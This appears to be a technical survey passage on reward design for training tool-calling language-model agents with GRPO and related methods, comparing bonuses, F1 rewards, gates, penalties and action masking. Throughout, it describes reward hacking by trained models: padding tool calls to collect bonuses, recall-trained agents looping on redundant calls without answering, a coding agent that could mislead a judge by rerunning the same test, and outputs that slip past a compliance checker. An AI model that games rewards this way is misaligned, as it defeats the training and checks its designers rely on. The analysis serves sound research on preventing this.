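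With the deduction, the bonus would have no effect in the usual form of GRPO. Rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so each would receive the same total bonus, −Φ(*s*₀), which would cancel out of every advantage when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. When training uses only a rollout's total reward, a bonus for calls can affect learning only if it changes how rollouts compare with each other, and the theorem was designed to prevent such changes.

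Potentials are more useful when training gives credit to individual steps. Klassen suggests setting each state's potential to an estimate of the best reward still obtainable from it. For the question about the two towers, that could be the chance of a correct answer, perhaps 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after the agent finds one height and 0.8 after it finds the other. The two searches then earn 0.2 and 0.3, and repeating either earns nothing. This estimate is hard to get, because a program that checks whether a call is valid doesn't measure how much closer the call brings the agent to the answer.

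### What ten valid calls are worth

The converse result says only that a bonus *may* favour a worse policy. Whether it does depends on its size compared with the reward for success. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, use a bonus per call in SPEAR, a training method that also replays the agent's own past successes. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu\,\min(1,\;0.1\,n) + R_{\text{format}}.$$

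The outcome reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the format reward adds 0.1 for correctly wrapped output. The variable *n* is the number of turns with a valid tool call, and the weight μ starts at 1.

An agent that succeeds with probability *p* has an average outcome reward of 2*p* − 1, so each percentage point of success adds 0.02. Going from three valid calls to ten raises the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. The seven extra calls therefore lower the average total reward only if they reduce the chance of success by more than 35 percentage points.

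Qin and colleagues capped the bonus to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls. With the cap, any successful rollout earns more than any failed one, because a failure with ten calls totals 0 and a success with no calls totals 1. But an agent that pads its work from three calls to ten still raises its average reward even if its success rate falls by 30 percentage points, because it receives the full bonus every time.

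The bonus also produces a training signal on tasks where every attempt fails. Suppose four failed rollouts contain two, three, five and ten valid calls. Their rewards are −0.8, −0.7, −0.5 and 0, with a mean of −0.5, so training reinforces the failed rollout with ten calls. The outcome reward alone would give all four the same score. SPEAR does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so that rollout's advantage is 0.5. Standard GRPO does, which would raise it to about 1.6.

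The case for accepting these risks is that early attempts at tool use tend to go badly. When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a code interpreter and no bonus, the model forgot to import modules, referred to undefined variables, indented its code wrongly and failed to print its results. It soon gave up coding and reasoned in text. The idealised equation of Hu and colleagues predicts such a decline in *I*, the share of attempts that use a tool, whenever their success rate *C* is below the rate *D* of attempts without one. If tool-using attempts earn an average bonus of *b*, the equation becomes

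$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)\,\bigl[\,2(C-D) + b\,\bigr].$$

The factor of 2 is the difference between the rewards for success and failure. With three valid calls per attempt, *b* is 0.3, and tool use keeps growing even if it lowers the success rate by as much as 15 percentage points. This gives the model time to improve its code until *C* exceeds *D*. If the tool never becomes useful, the model still keeps calling it to earn the bonus.

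SPEAR therefore reduces the bonus during training. At step *t*, the weight is

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{200}\right)$$

for the first 200 steps, and zero from then on.

| Training step | Weight μ | Gain from making ten calls instead of three | Fall in success that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 35 points |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 30 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 17.5 points |
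| 150 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 200 and later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bonus stayed at full strength, the model learned to call the interpreter but then kept adding turns and collecting the bonus. Unlike the bicycle, which could circle indefinitely, the model had limited context. The calls eventually took up so much of it that the model could no longer submit a final answer, and accuracy fell.

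The effect of the decaying bonus depends on the model. Qin and colleagues compared training on replayed successes with and without the bonus. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, the bonus raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 77.3% to 88.9%, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 90.6% to 85.2%. Across two benchmarks and two training algorithms, the bonus helped the larger model in two of four cases and hurt it in the other two. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-32B gained 3.2 points with a context of 16,000 tokens but only 0.5 with a context twice as long. These results roughly fit the idea that the bonus rewards practice with tools. Qin and colleagues advise removing the bonus almost at once if the model already handles its tools well.

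Agents may also keep calling tools often after the bonus ends. On a collection of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter SPEAR model made 14.48 searches per question, well above the cap of ten, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the encouragement early in training. The model beat Search-R1 on average, by 40.7% to 38.5%, with its largest gains on questions that need several facts, but it did worse on two of the three sets that need only one fact. A faster but less exact search index may explain some of that loss. There is also no search count from a run without the bonus for comparison. Still, once the bonus ends, the outcome reward gives the model little reason to drop searches that don't harm its answers.

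### Paying for every correct call

A more careful scheme rewards only the calls that a task requires, so repeating a correct call adds no reward. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this scheme in chemistry, and the model still learned to make many useless calls.

Dariani and colleagues used ChemToolBench, whose harder chemistry questions take two to six dependent tool calls, 3.15 on average. In a typical question, the agent looks up a compound's identification number in a database, then uses it to fetch the compound's molecular weight. Every question comes with a checked chain of reference calls, which a program can compare with the agent's. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards. They skipped the usual initial training on worked examples so that it would not hide a fault in the reward.

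One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. The other three used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that belong in the chain:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Reward in training | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Episodes with no answer |
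|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls and arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 on tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 on calls and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 on tool names, plus a check of the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The model trained on recall found 98.25% of the tools it needed, more than any other model, but only 19.70% of its calls were in the reference chain. In 97% of episodes it used up its budget of calls without giving an answer. It averaged 18.33 calls per episode, above the limit of 16 turns, presumably because some turns contained several calls. Nearly half of its calls went to a tool it had already used, though that figure would include lookups for different compounds as well as exact repeats.

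This reward neither credits nor penalizes repeated calls, so an agent that isn't sure whether it has found every reference call can only gain by trying another tool. Giving an answer ends the attempt and earns nothing, because the reward ignores the answer. Two of the F1 rewards also ignore the answer but penalize extra calls, and the models trained on them always finished, so the missing penalty was enough to keep agents from finishing.

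The F1 score penalizes extra calls. If the agent makes all three reference calls and *k* others, its precision is 3/(3 + *k*) and its F1 is 6/(6 + *k*). One extra call lowers the score from 1 to 0.86, three lower it to 0.67, and fifteen lower it to 0.29. In the test after training, the agent trained with the recall reward had a Tool F1 (the F1 score on tool names) of 32.82 out of 100. The best of the three F1 rewards gave 95.38. Dariani and colleagues chose a different F1 reward for their main system because it did best on arguments and returned values. Its Tool F1 was 92.11.

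Most of that gap exists because the recall reward made the model worse. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B had a Tool F1 of 85.62, and its precision and recall imply that it made about 3.2 calls per question, which is roughly as many as it should. After training on recall, it called tools six times as often as it should. The chosen F1 reward improved on the untrained model by 6.5 points. It helped Llama-3.1-8B much more. That model called far too many tools before training, and its precision rose from 36.70% to 95.31% without any warm-up.

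A high score on tool calls does not guarantee a good answer. In the full system, Dariani and colleagues trained each model first on worked examples and then with the F1 reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the second stage raised Tool F1 from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of answers that a judge model accepted fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. That is a drop of 11 answers on 200 test questions, which could be chance, and for Qwen2.5-7B the share rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. Still, the reward would not have prevented a real decline.

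Adding a check of the answer did not help in this experiment because the check was too strict. It searched the agent's answer for an exact copy of every value the tools returned. Only 57% of the numerical values matched exactly, although the agent had reported 92% of them to within 1%. An agent that sensibly rounded a molecular weight lost reward. Training with this combination was the least stable of the three F1 runs.

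The experiment covers one benchmark and, for the comparison of rewards, one model. It also depends on reference chains, which most tasks lack.

### Counting solved sub-tasks instead

A designer can do without a reference chain if a program can check intermediate results. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, split each question into sub-questions with known answers and wrote Python tools that can supply those answers. The reward depends on how many sub-tasks the agent solves and how many calls it makes, and it leaves the agent free to choose its own route. If a task has *n* sub-tasks and the agent solves *m* of them in *c* calls, then

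$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+c}.$$

(The published formula for precision adds a tiny constant to *c* to avoid division by zero.)

Tian and colleagues trained the same starting model in separate runs that rewarded recall alone, precision alone or F1, and kept everything else fixed. Only the F1 run remained stable. Under recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply, the rollouts became so long that training grew unstable, and the run collapsed. The chemistry experiment failed in the same way, although its tasks and its method of recognising useful work were different. Under precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply and became too low for tasks with several steps. This run also collapsed, though later.

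A task with four sub-tasks shows what each reward favours.

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one sub-task in one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Solves two in two calls | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Solves all four in four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves all four in eight calls | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Solves all four in thirty calls | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

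Recall is the same whether an agent solves the same sub-tasks in four calls or thirty. An agent can get perfect precision by solving the easiest sub-task and stopping, and stopping is the safe choice because any further call might fail and lower the score. Unlike the bonus that led Ye and colleagues' model to stop calling tools, precision alone still gives an agent a reason to make one call, because an agent that solves nothing scores zero.

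The agent has to be able to learn to avoid the penalty for extra calls. During training, Tian and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the model's list, some of them close in meaning to the right ones. Of all the versions they tried, the one without these tools performed worst. A model that sees only the tools it needs has little chance to make a wrong choice, so it learns almost nothing from the precision half of the reward.

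With the full method, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 48.50% to 58.13% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. The average number of steps per sub-task barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.2. The F1 reward seems to have kept the number of calls steady while the model learned to make better ones.

The table also shows a flaw in F1, which can give complete and incomplete solutions the same score. Finishing all four sub-tasks in eight calls scores 0.67, as does finishing three in five calls, or finishing two in two calls and then stopping. If rollouts like these appear in one group, GRPO gives them equal advantages, although a user who needs the complete answer would accept only the first.

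The formula also determines when an agent scores higher by giving up. After solving *m* of *n* sub-tasks in *c* calls, the agent raises its score by solving another only if that takes fewer than (*n* + *c*)/*m* further calls. If it has solved two of four sub-tasks in two calls, the limit is three. Solving a third with one failed call and one successful call raises the score, but solving it in four calls lowers the score. In the second case the agent scores higher by skipping the sub-task, even if the final answer depends on it.

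A designer can move this limit by giving recall more weight. The F2 score, a standard variant that treats recall as twice as important as precision, equals 5*m*/(4*n* + *c*) here. Solving all four sub-tasks in eight calls then scores 0.83, compared with 0.56 for solving two sub-tasks in two calls. The complete attempt would have to take 20 calls for its score to fall to 0.56. However, F2 penalizes waste less than F1 does. One unnecessary call after a perfect attempt lowers the score by 0.05 under F2, compared with 0.11 under F1.

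## Which rules enforce valid actions, and how do they enter the reward?

An F1 reward treats every unproductive call the same way, whether it failed to parse, repeated an earlier search or was a reasonable attempt that found nothing. A validity rule targets a specific fault, such as a missing argument or a third identical command. The same rule can have opposite effects on the same rollout, depending on whether a violation reduces the reward, cancels it or ends the rollout.

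### Deduct, cancel or stop

Let *S* be the outcome reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *V* be the number of violations in the rollout. A soft penalty subtracts a fixed amount *c* for each violation:

$$R = S - cV.$$

The 0.1 that *RAGEN* deducts for badly formatted output is a penalty of this kind. A gate instead cancels the reward after any violation:

$$R = S \times \mathbf{1}[V = 0],$$

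where the last factor is 1 if there are no violations and 0 otherwise. A designer can also end the rollout at the first violation and give it a fixed negative reward, so that the agent never reaches an answer.

We return to the four attempts at the tower question, assuming that the three failed calls in B and the three in D are all malformed. The table gives each attempt's advantage under each rule.

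| Rollout | Outcome reward only | 0.1 off per failed call | Gate | Stop at the first failed call, reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, no failed calls | +1 | +1.25 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| B: correct, three failed calls | +1 | +0.67 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| C: wrong, no failed calls | −1 | −0.67 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| D: no answer, three failed calls | −1 | −1.25 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

With the soft penalty, B's reward falls to 0.7, but its advantage is still positive, so training keeps making B's three failed calls more likely. If the designer floors rewards at zero, D scores 0 instead of −0.3, and B's advantage is +0.63.

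The penalty still has some effect, because training now favours A over B. In the idealised model of Hu and colleagues, rollouts like A grow faster than rollouts like B, so the share of correct rollouts that contain failed calls falls instead of staying constant. Once the average reward passes B's 0.7, rollouts like B also become rarer overall.

In this group, any deduction large enough to discourage B's broken calls would also encourage C's wrong subtraction. If the total deduction for three failed calls is *p*, the four rewards are 1, 1 − *p*, 0 and −*p*, with a mean of (1 − *p*)/2. B is above the mean by (1 − *p*)/2 and C is below it by the same amount, so B's advantage becomes negative only when *p* exceeds 1, which is also when C's becomes positive.

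The gate discourages both, but it gives B the same advantage as a wrong answer, so training penalizes B's correct subtraction as much as C's incorrect one. The gate can also remove the only reward in a group. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts and half of those successes contain a violation, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains any reward falls from 34% to 18%.

Stopping the rollout has the strongest effect. B and D now score −1, so the group's average is −0.25. C's reward of 0 is above that average, so training reinforces C's wrong answer because its calls were well formed.

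### Gates inside a larger reward

A gate can also act on just one part of a reward. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained an assistant for financial advisers that has 20 tools for looking up portfolios, funds and client records. The reward is a sum of four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{compliance}}.$$

The correctness part is itself a product:

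$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

*S*<sub>name</sub> is 0 if the agent called any tool that does not exist, and 1 otherwise. *S*<sub>coverage</sub> is the share of the required tools that it called, and *S*<sub>accuracy</sub> measures how accurate its arguments were when the calls ran in a test environment. Liu multiplies the three scores so that the agent cannot make up for a wrong tool name with good arguments. If an agent calls every required tool with the right arguments but also makes one call to a tool it has invented, the product is 0, whereas the average would be 0.67.

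The product also hides progress, because an agent that keeps inventing a tool name can't raise its correctness score by improving its arguments. Only 45% of rollouts had a correctness score above zero when GRPO training began, and 78% did by the end.

The product also conflicts with an earlier stage of training. In about 5% of the worked examples that the model first learns from, an agent calls a nonexistent tool, reads the error message and then chooses the right tool. Under the reward as described, the same recovery scores zero for correctness.

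The format part is 1 if the JSON parses, the fields and tool names are right and the model has written out its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Liu calls this a gate and writes that a rollout that fails it cannot be positively reinforced, however good the rest is. The published formula adds the parts, however, so failing the format check costs just one point. A rollout that omits its reasoning but is otherwise perfect scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A well-formed rollout that calls half of the required tools with 80% accuracy and takes twice as many steps as necessary scores 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4. To act as a gate, the format score would have to multiply the others:

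$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{efficiency}}) + R_{\text{compliance}}.$$

The rollout without reasoning would then score 0.

Gates can enforce the order of calls as well. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, compare the agent's calls with a set *G* of reference calls:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} m(g)\,o(g).$$

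Here *m*(*g*) is 1 if the agent made the reference call *g* with the right tool and argument names, and *o*(*g*) is 1 only if every call that *g* depends on came earlier. In the tower task, the subtraction depends on both searches. If an agent subtracts remembered heights before searching, it gets credit for the two searches but not for the subtraction.

This rule targets premature calls like those in *CostBench*. Abdelaziz and colleagues find the dependencies by asking a language model, for each pair of tools, whether one has to run before the other.

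### Ending the attempt

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated apps with their own databases and tools. They trained Qwen3 models on 526 of these apps. The agent can't see an app's tools at the start. It uses `list_tools` to list them and `call_tool` to run one.

A program checks the rollout against five rules. Every message from the agent must contain reasoning. Any tool it calls must exist, and the arguments must be valid JSON that fits the tool's schema. The agent must call `list_tools` exactly once, before any other tool. If it takes several turns, at least one call after `list_tools` must succeed.

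A violation ends the attempt with a reward of −1. An attempt that ends normally earns 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A judge model assigns one of these three rewards based on the rollout and a program's comparison of the database before and after the attempt.

An error from the server also ends the attempt, but with a reward of 0. This is one way to handle execution errors, which don't show who is at fault. It is imperfect, since Wang and colleagues found that about 4% of the environments' results during training were errors, most of them caused by particular behaviours of the agent. In those cases, the agent received 0 instead of the penalty.

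Ending a rollout at the first malformed call or server error saves the compute needed to generate the rest, which can be long. But because no training rollout continues past such an error, the model gets no practice in what to do after one. *Search-R1* instead lets the agent try again after an improper request.

The penalty can also affect calls made before the violation. Wang and colleagues describe a reward of −1 for the offending step and 0 for earlier steps, but their published training objective applies a single advantage to every turn of a rollout. As written, if the tenth call is malformed, the objective also makes the nine valid calls before it less likely.

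### Rules against repetition and excess

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained customer-service agents in an environment that deliberately makes tools fail, so trying again is often right. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or an out-of-date result, until the episode reaches its fault limit. In some episodes, one tool or every useful tool is also blocked throughout.

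The reward for a completed task is a product of two discounts:

$$R = e \times \rho, \qquad e = \max\bigl(0.3,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0, L - 12)\bigr).$$

The first discount, *e*, depends on the length *L* of the episode. It costs nothing up to a length of 12, then 0.02 for each further unit, so an episode of length 20 keeps 84% of its reward. The second, ρ, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on repetition, and it reaches 0 when the agent makes four or more identical calls. If the agent does not complete the task, it earns partial credit:

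$$R = 0.3 \times \frac{\text{matched actions}}{\text{required actions}} \times \rho.$$

The limit of four suits this environment. The same tool never fails at random more than twice in a row, so an agent retrying after a random failure succeeds by its third try. If the tool is blocked for the whole episode, a fourth try won't help. The rule could still catch a sensible agent that needed three tries to read an order and had to read it again after changing the order.

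Because ρ multiplies the reward, the same repetition takes more away from a higher reward. At ρ = 0.5, a short completed episode loses 0.5, a failed one that matched half of the required actions loses 0.075, and a failed one that matched none loses nothing. A long completed episode can also earn less than a failed one. At a length above 32 and with ρ = 0.5, a completed task earns less than 0.3, the reward an agent can get by matching every required action without completing the task.

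The multiplier also becomes useless if every rollout in a group contains repetition, because they all score zero and their advantages are therefore all zero. Chen and colleagues also needed a KL penalty. Without it, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the repetition rate rose above 80%.

Rules against excess count all calls, including different ones. In *ToolRLA*, the efficiency part of the reward compares the number of steps *k* with the smallest number *k*\* in an annotated solution:

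$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k - k^*}{k^*}\right).$$

On a task that needs four steps, the first extra step lowers the efficiency score by 0.25, and an attempt with eight steps scores 0. The formula as printed gives more than 1 for stopping early, up to 1.75 for a single step. Liu gives the range as 0 to 1, so the software presumably caps the score. Even with a cap, an agent that stops after one step gets full marks for efficiency, and only the coverage score penalizes it.

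Abdelaziz and colleagues allow some slack before any penalty applies. If the reference solution has *n*\* calls and the agent makes *n*, then

$$B = n^* + \lceil 0.5\,n^* \rceil, \qquad R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}.$$

The brackets around 0.5 *n*\* mean rounding up. A four-call task has a budget *B* of six calls and a one-call task has a budget of two, so the agent can look something up or recover from one mistake without losing reward. But under the F1 reward in *ASTRA*, even the first unnecessary call lowers the score.

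The penalty for exceeding the budget is very small. It has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so a seventh call on a four-call task lowers the reward by 0.0125. Coverage has a weight of 0.5, so matching one more of the four reference calls raises the reward by 0.125. An agent could therefore make ten calls beyond its budget to find one missing step and end with the same reward, if the extra calls were valid and used tools from the reference solution.

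Their reward also contains a graded validity score, which gives each call a third of a point for naming an existing tool, a third for having all the required arguments with the right types, and a third for running without error. The average score over all calls is added to the total reward with a weight of 0.5, so an agent can gain reward by repeating valid calls. Suppose the three failed calls in rollout B were well formed and failed only when run. B's four calls then average 0.75. If the agent repeats its one successful calculation four more times, the average rises to 0.875, which adds 0.0625 to the reward. The penalty for exceeding the five-call budget by three is only 0.045, so the four useless calls increase the total reward.

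*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with a reward for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or checking a repair. A judge model decides whether the agent has met some of the conditions for completing a stage. One condition requires repeated attempts to fix the problem and test again, and an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. Wang and colleagues wrote rules against this sort of behaviour.

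Their software therefore flags a step in six cases:

- It runs the same command for the third time in a row.
- It only waits or exits.
- It uses a shell command only to print fixed text.
- It runs a script that does nothing but print fixed text.
- It takes no action, although it isn't the final step.
- It reruns a command within the same stage when no call has changed the environment.

Python code parses the commands, and predicates in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, describe the properties to check. Under the last rule, whether an agent may repeat a call depends on the state of the environment. For example, it can rerun a test only after editing the code. This works where only the agent's own calls change the environment, so it would not help with the mailbox in *MEMTRACK*, which other people's messages can change.

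Let α be +1 if the agent solved the task and −1 if it didn't, and let β be +1 or −1 for the stage that a step belongs to. An unflagged step earns

$$r = \alpha + w\beta,$$

where *w* is 0.5 for a solved task and 0.2 for an unsolved one. A flagged step earns the smaller of *r* and −1. The rules can only lower the reward, so an agent has no bonus to collect by satisfying them.

Wang and colleagues calculate an advantage for each step, comparing it only with steps from the same stage of the work. Suppose a stage contains ten steps across the group, all from attempts that completed the stage and solved the task, and the software flags one step as a pointless repeat. The flagged step earns −1 and the other nine earn 1.5 each, which gives advantages of −3 and +0.33. Training can then discourage one bad call in a successful rollout and reinforce the rest, which none of the penalties on rollout B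 as a whole could do.

Flagging a step doesn't always change its reward. In an unsolved attempt, a step in a failed stage already earns −1.2, so flagging it makes no difference. The rules and the stage rewards apply only when none of the group's attempts solved the task or at least 75% of them did. In all other groups, every step earns α, and a pointless repeat in a successful attempt gets full credit.

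### Why a small penalty is not small on a hard task

Suppose all four attempts at a difficult question fail, and two of them lose 0.1 for a malformed call. The rewards are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO gives the two attempts without a malformed call an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers received in the original group. A deduction of 0.001 or 100 would give the same advantages.

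On such a task, the agent learns only to avoid the violation. Training reinforces everything in the two clean attempts, including whatever made their answers wrong. If those attempts were clean because they made fewer calls, training also favours making fewer calls, even though hard questions often need tools most. At the extreme, an agent could avoid malformed calls by making no calls at all, but Agent World Model rules this out by treating an attempt that never calls `list_tools` as a violation.

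These groups are common. In Agent World Model, each of the three sizes of Qwen3 failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of its training tasks. Rollouts on those tasks could differ in reward only through format violations and the 0.1 for partial completion. Wang and colleagues used groups of 16, so one malformed rollout among fifteen ordinary failures would receive an advantage of −3.87, and each of the others +0.26.

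*Lean4AgenticRL* deliberately uses the same effect. When every attempt at a task fails, a step receives a reward of −0.8 in a completed stage and −1.2 in a failed one, and normalisation scales the 0.4 difference up to a full-sized training signal. What the agent learns then depends on whether the stages measure progress.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a task that asks for a set of text-replacement rules that generate every legal chess move. The untrained model and two intermediate versions failed, but they completed 2 of 8, 4 of 7 and 5 of 6 stages, respectively. The final version solved the task. This is a single chosen example, and the stage scores come from a later analysis of finished attempts, but it shows how a reward for stages can distinguish failed attempts by how much progress they made, which a check for malformed calls cannot do.

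A designer who wants small penalties to stay small can skip the division by the standard deviation, as SPEAR does. The advantages on the hard question are then +0.05 and −0.05. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), a 2026 variant of GRPO, keeps the division but normalises each reward separately before adding them. For rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout *i* is

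$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

A reward that is the same for the whole group contributes zero. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of tasks.

GDPO is mainly meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. GRPO gives two rollouts advantages of +1 and −1 whether one is better only in correctness or in both correctness and format. GDPO with equal weights gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second, before the rescaling.

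This helps on hard tasks only if the designer applies the 0.1 as a weight after normalisation. If the deduction is part of the raw reward and the weights are equal, normalisation removes the effect of its size, and the four failures still receive +1, +1, −1 and −1. The penalty also becomes as important as correctness in groups where GRPO would have kept it minor.

| Rollout | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, penalty weight 0.1 |
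|---|---|---|
| A: correct, no failed calls | +2 | +1.1 |
| B: correct, three failed calls | 0 | +0.9 |
| C: wrong, no failed calls | 0 | −0.9 |
| D: no answer, three failed calls | −2 | −1.1 |
| Hard task, clean failure | +1 | +0.1 |
| Hard task, failure with a malformed call | −1 | −0.1 |

The final rescaling preserves these proportions. If the batch contained only these two groups, the advantages for the hard task would become +0.14 and −0.14, and B's would become +1.26. GDPO with a small weight therefore stops a minor rule from dominating the tasks the agent can't yet solve. It doesn't distinguish B's failed calls from its correct one, because they all still receive the same advantage.

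### How large must the penalty be?

Some rules are so important that no success should make up for breaking them. Suppose the other parts of the reward add up to at most *M* for a rollout that breaks the rule and to at least *m* for one that doesn't. With a penalty of λ, the best violating rollout scores *M* − λ and the worst valid one scores *m*. Every violating rollout scores below every valid one if

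$$\lambda > M - m.$$

The penalty has to exceed 1 if the outcome reward is 0 or 1, and 2 if success earns 1 and failure earns −1.

A designer who cares more about correct answers needs the reverse condition, that every correct rollout scores above every wrong one. This holds as long as *cN* < 1, where *N* is the maximum number of violations in a rollout and *c* is the penalty for each. With a limit of 16 calls, *c* has to be below 0.0625. A penalty of 0.1 satisfies neither condition. A wrong rollout with no failed calls scores 0, while a correct one scores 0.7 with three failed calls and −0.1 with eleven.

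Agent World Model meets the first condition because a violation earns −1 and every other outcome earns at least 0. A gate that sets the reward to zero nearly meets it, but a violating rollout then earns the same as a valid one that earned nothing. The flags in *Lean4AgenticRL* don't meet it, because a flagged step can earn −1 while an unflagged step in a failed stage of an unsolved task earns −1.2.

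The compliance part of the reward in *ToolRLA* is a hard constraint of this kind. An answer loses 10 points if it promises returns, recommends individual shares or invents data. The other three parts of the reward add up to between 0 and 3, so the penalty must exceed 3 to score every violating answer below every compliant one. With a penalty of 10, the best violating answer scores −7, well below the minimum of 0 for a compliant answer.

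A penalty of 5 would also meet the condition, since the best violating rollout would score −2. But Liu reports that 5 was insufficient and that 20 brought no further gain, and gives no measurements for either. The ordering of the rewards can't explain the difference between 5 and 10, and the advantages explain little of it. For example, a group of eight rollouts, the size *ToolRLA* uses, might have seven valid ones that score 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 and 3, and one that would score a perfect 3 but breaks the compliance rule.

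| Penalty λ | Advantage of the violating rollout | Advantage of the best valid rollout | Advantage of the worst valid rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.35 | +1.35 | −1.73 |
| 5 | −2.44 | +1.04 | −0.35 |
| 10 | −2.60 | +0.70 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −2.64 | +0.53 | +0.22 |

A single rollout in a group of eight can't have an advantage below −√7, or about −2.65, and a penalty of 5 already produces most of the effect. Larger penalties mainly shrink the differences in advantage between the valid rollouts. The gap between the best and worst of them is 3.08 without a penalty but only 0.32 with a penalty of 20. At penalties of 10 or more, even the worst valid rollout has a positive advantage, so training reinforces a poor rollout because another one in the group broke the rule.

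A more plausible explanation for why 5 was too small is that the checker misses some violations. The derivation assumes that it catches them all. If it catches only a share *d*, the average penalty per violation is *d*λ, which deters the agent only when it exceeds what the agent gains from the violation. In the worst case that gain is the full 3 points, so the checker must catch more than 60% of violations for a penalty of 5 to work, more than 30% for a penalty of 10, and more than 15% for a penalty of 20.

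The checker in *ToolRLA* searches the text for forbidden patterns and then applies a small trained classifier, which is not strictly a validity rule. It misses some violations. When asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals, one version of the assistant added that she might be losing confidence in the market and advised monitoring her emotional state. The answer contained no forbidden phrase and passed the check.

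If a checker never catches a certain kind of violation, *d* is zero and no value of λ discourages it. For such cases, Liu added a final training stage using 2,038 pairs of answers, in each of which compliance officers had marked the better answer.

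## Is it better to block an invalid action than to penalise it?

A penalty affects an agent only after it has broken a rule and a checker has noticed. Action masking prevents the violation by removing the invalid action before the agent chooses. Masking is common in game-playing agents because a program can usually work out which moves are legal. For tool calls, its value depends on whether a program can recognise a bad call in advance and whether the mask stays in place when people use the agent.

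### From scores to probabilities

Suppose an agent in the tower task has to choose between three tool names, `search`, `calculate` and `wikipedia`, and the last of these doesn't exist. The network gives each name a score *z*, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A mask replaces the score of an invalid action with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before this calculation. The last two columns of the table show which way training moves each score if the agent picks `calculate` and receives an advantage of 1.

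| Tool | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask | Update without mask | Update with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| `calculate` | 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 | +0.84 | +0.73 |
| `wikipedia` (invalid) | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |

The mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid tools, so `search` is still 2.7 times as likely as `calculate`. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that the update in the last column is a correct policy gradient for the masked agent. But this update leaves the score of `wikipedia` at 2, so the agent may well start calling the missing tool again if someone later removes the mask.

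### Why penalties failed on larger maps

Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalising them in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns a reward of 1 when a worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker returns it to base. Each action has eight parts, including which unit should act, what it should do and which target it should attack. They combine into about 2.4 million possible actions on a 4×4 map and about 3 billion on a 24×24 map. Usually only two units can act, so a random choice of unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map and about 0.35% of the time on the 24×24 map.

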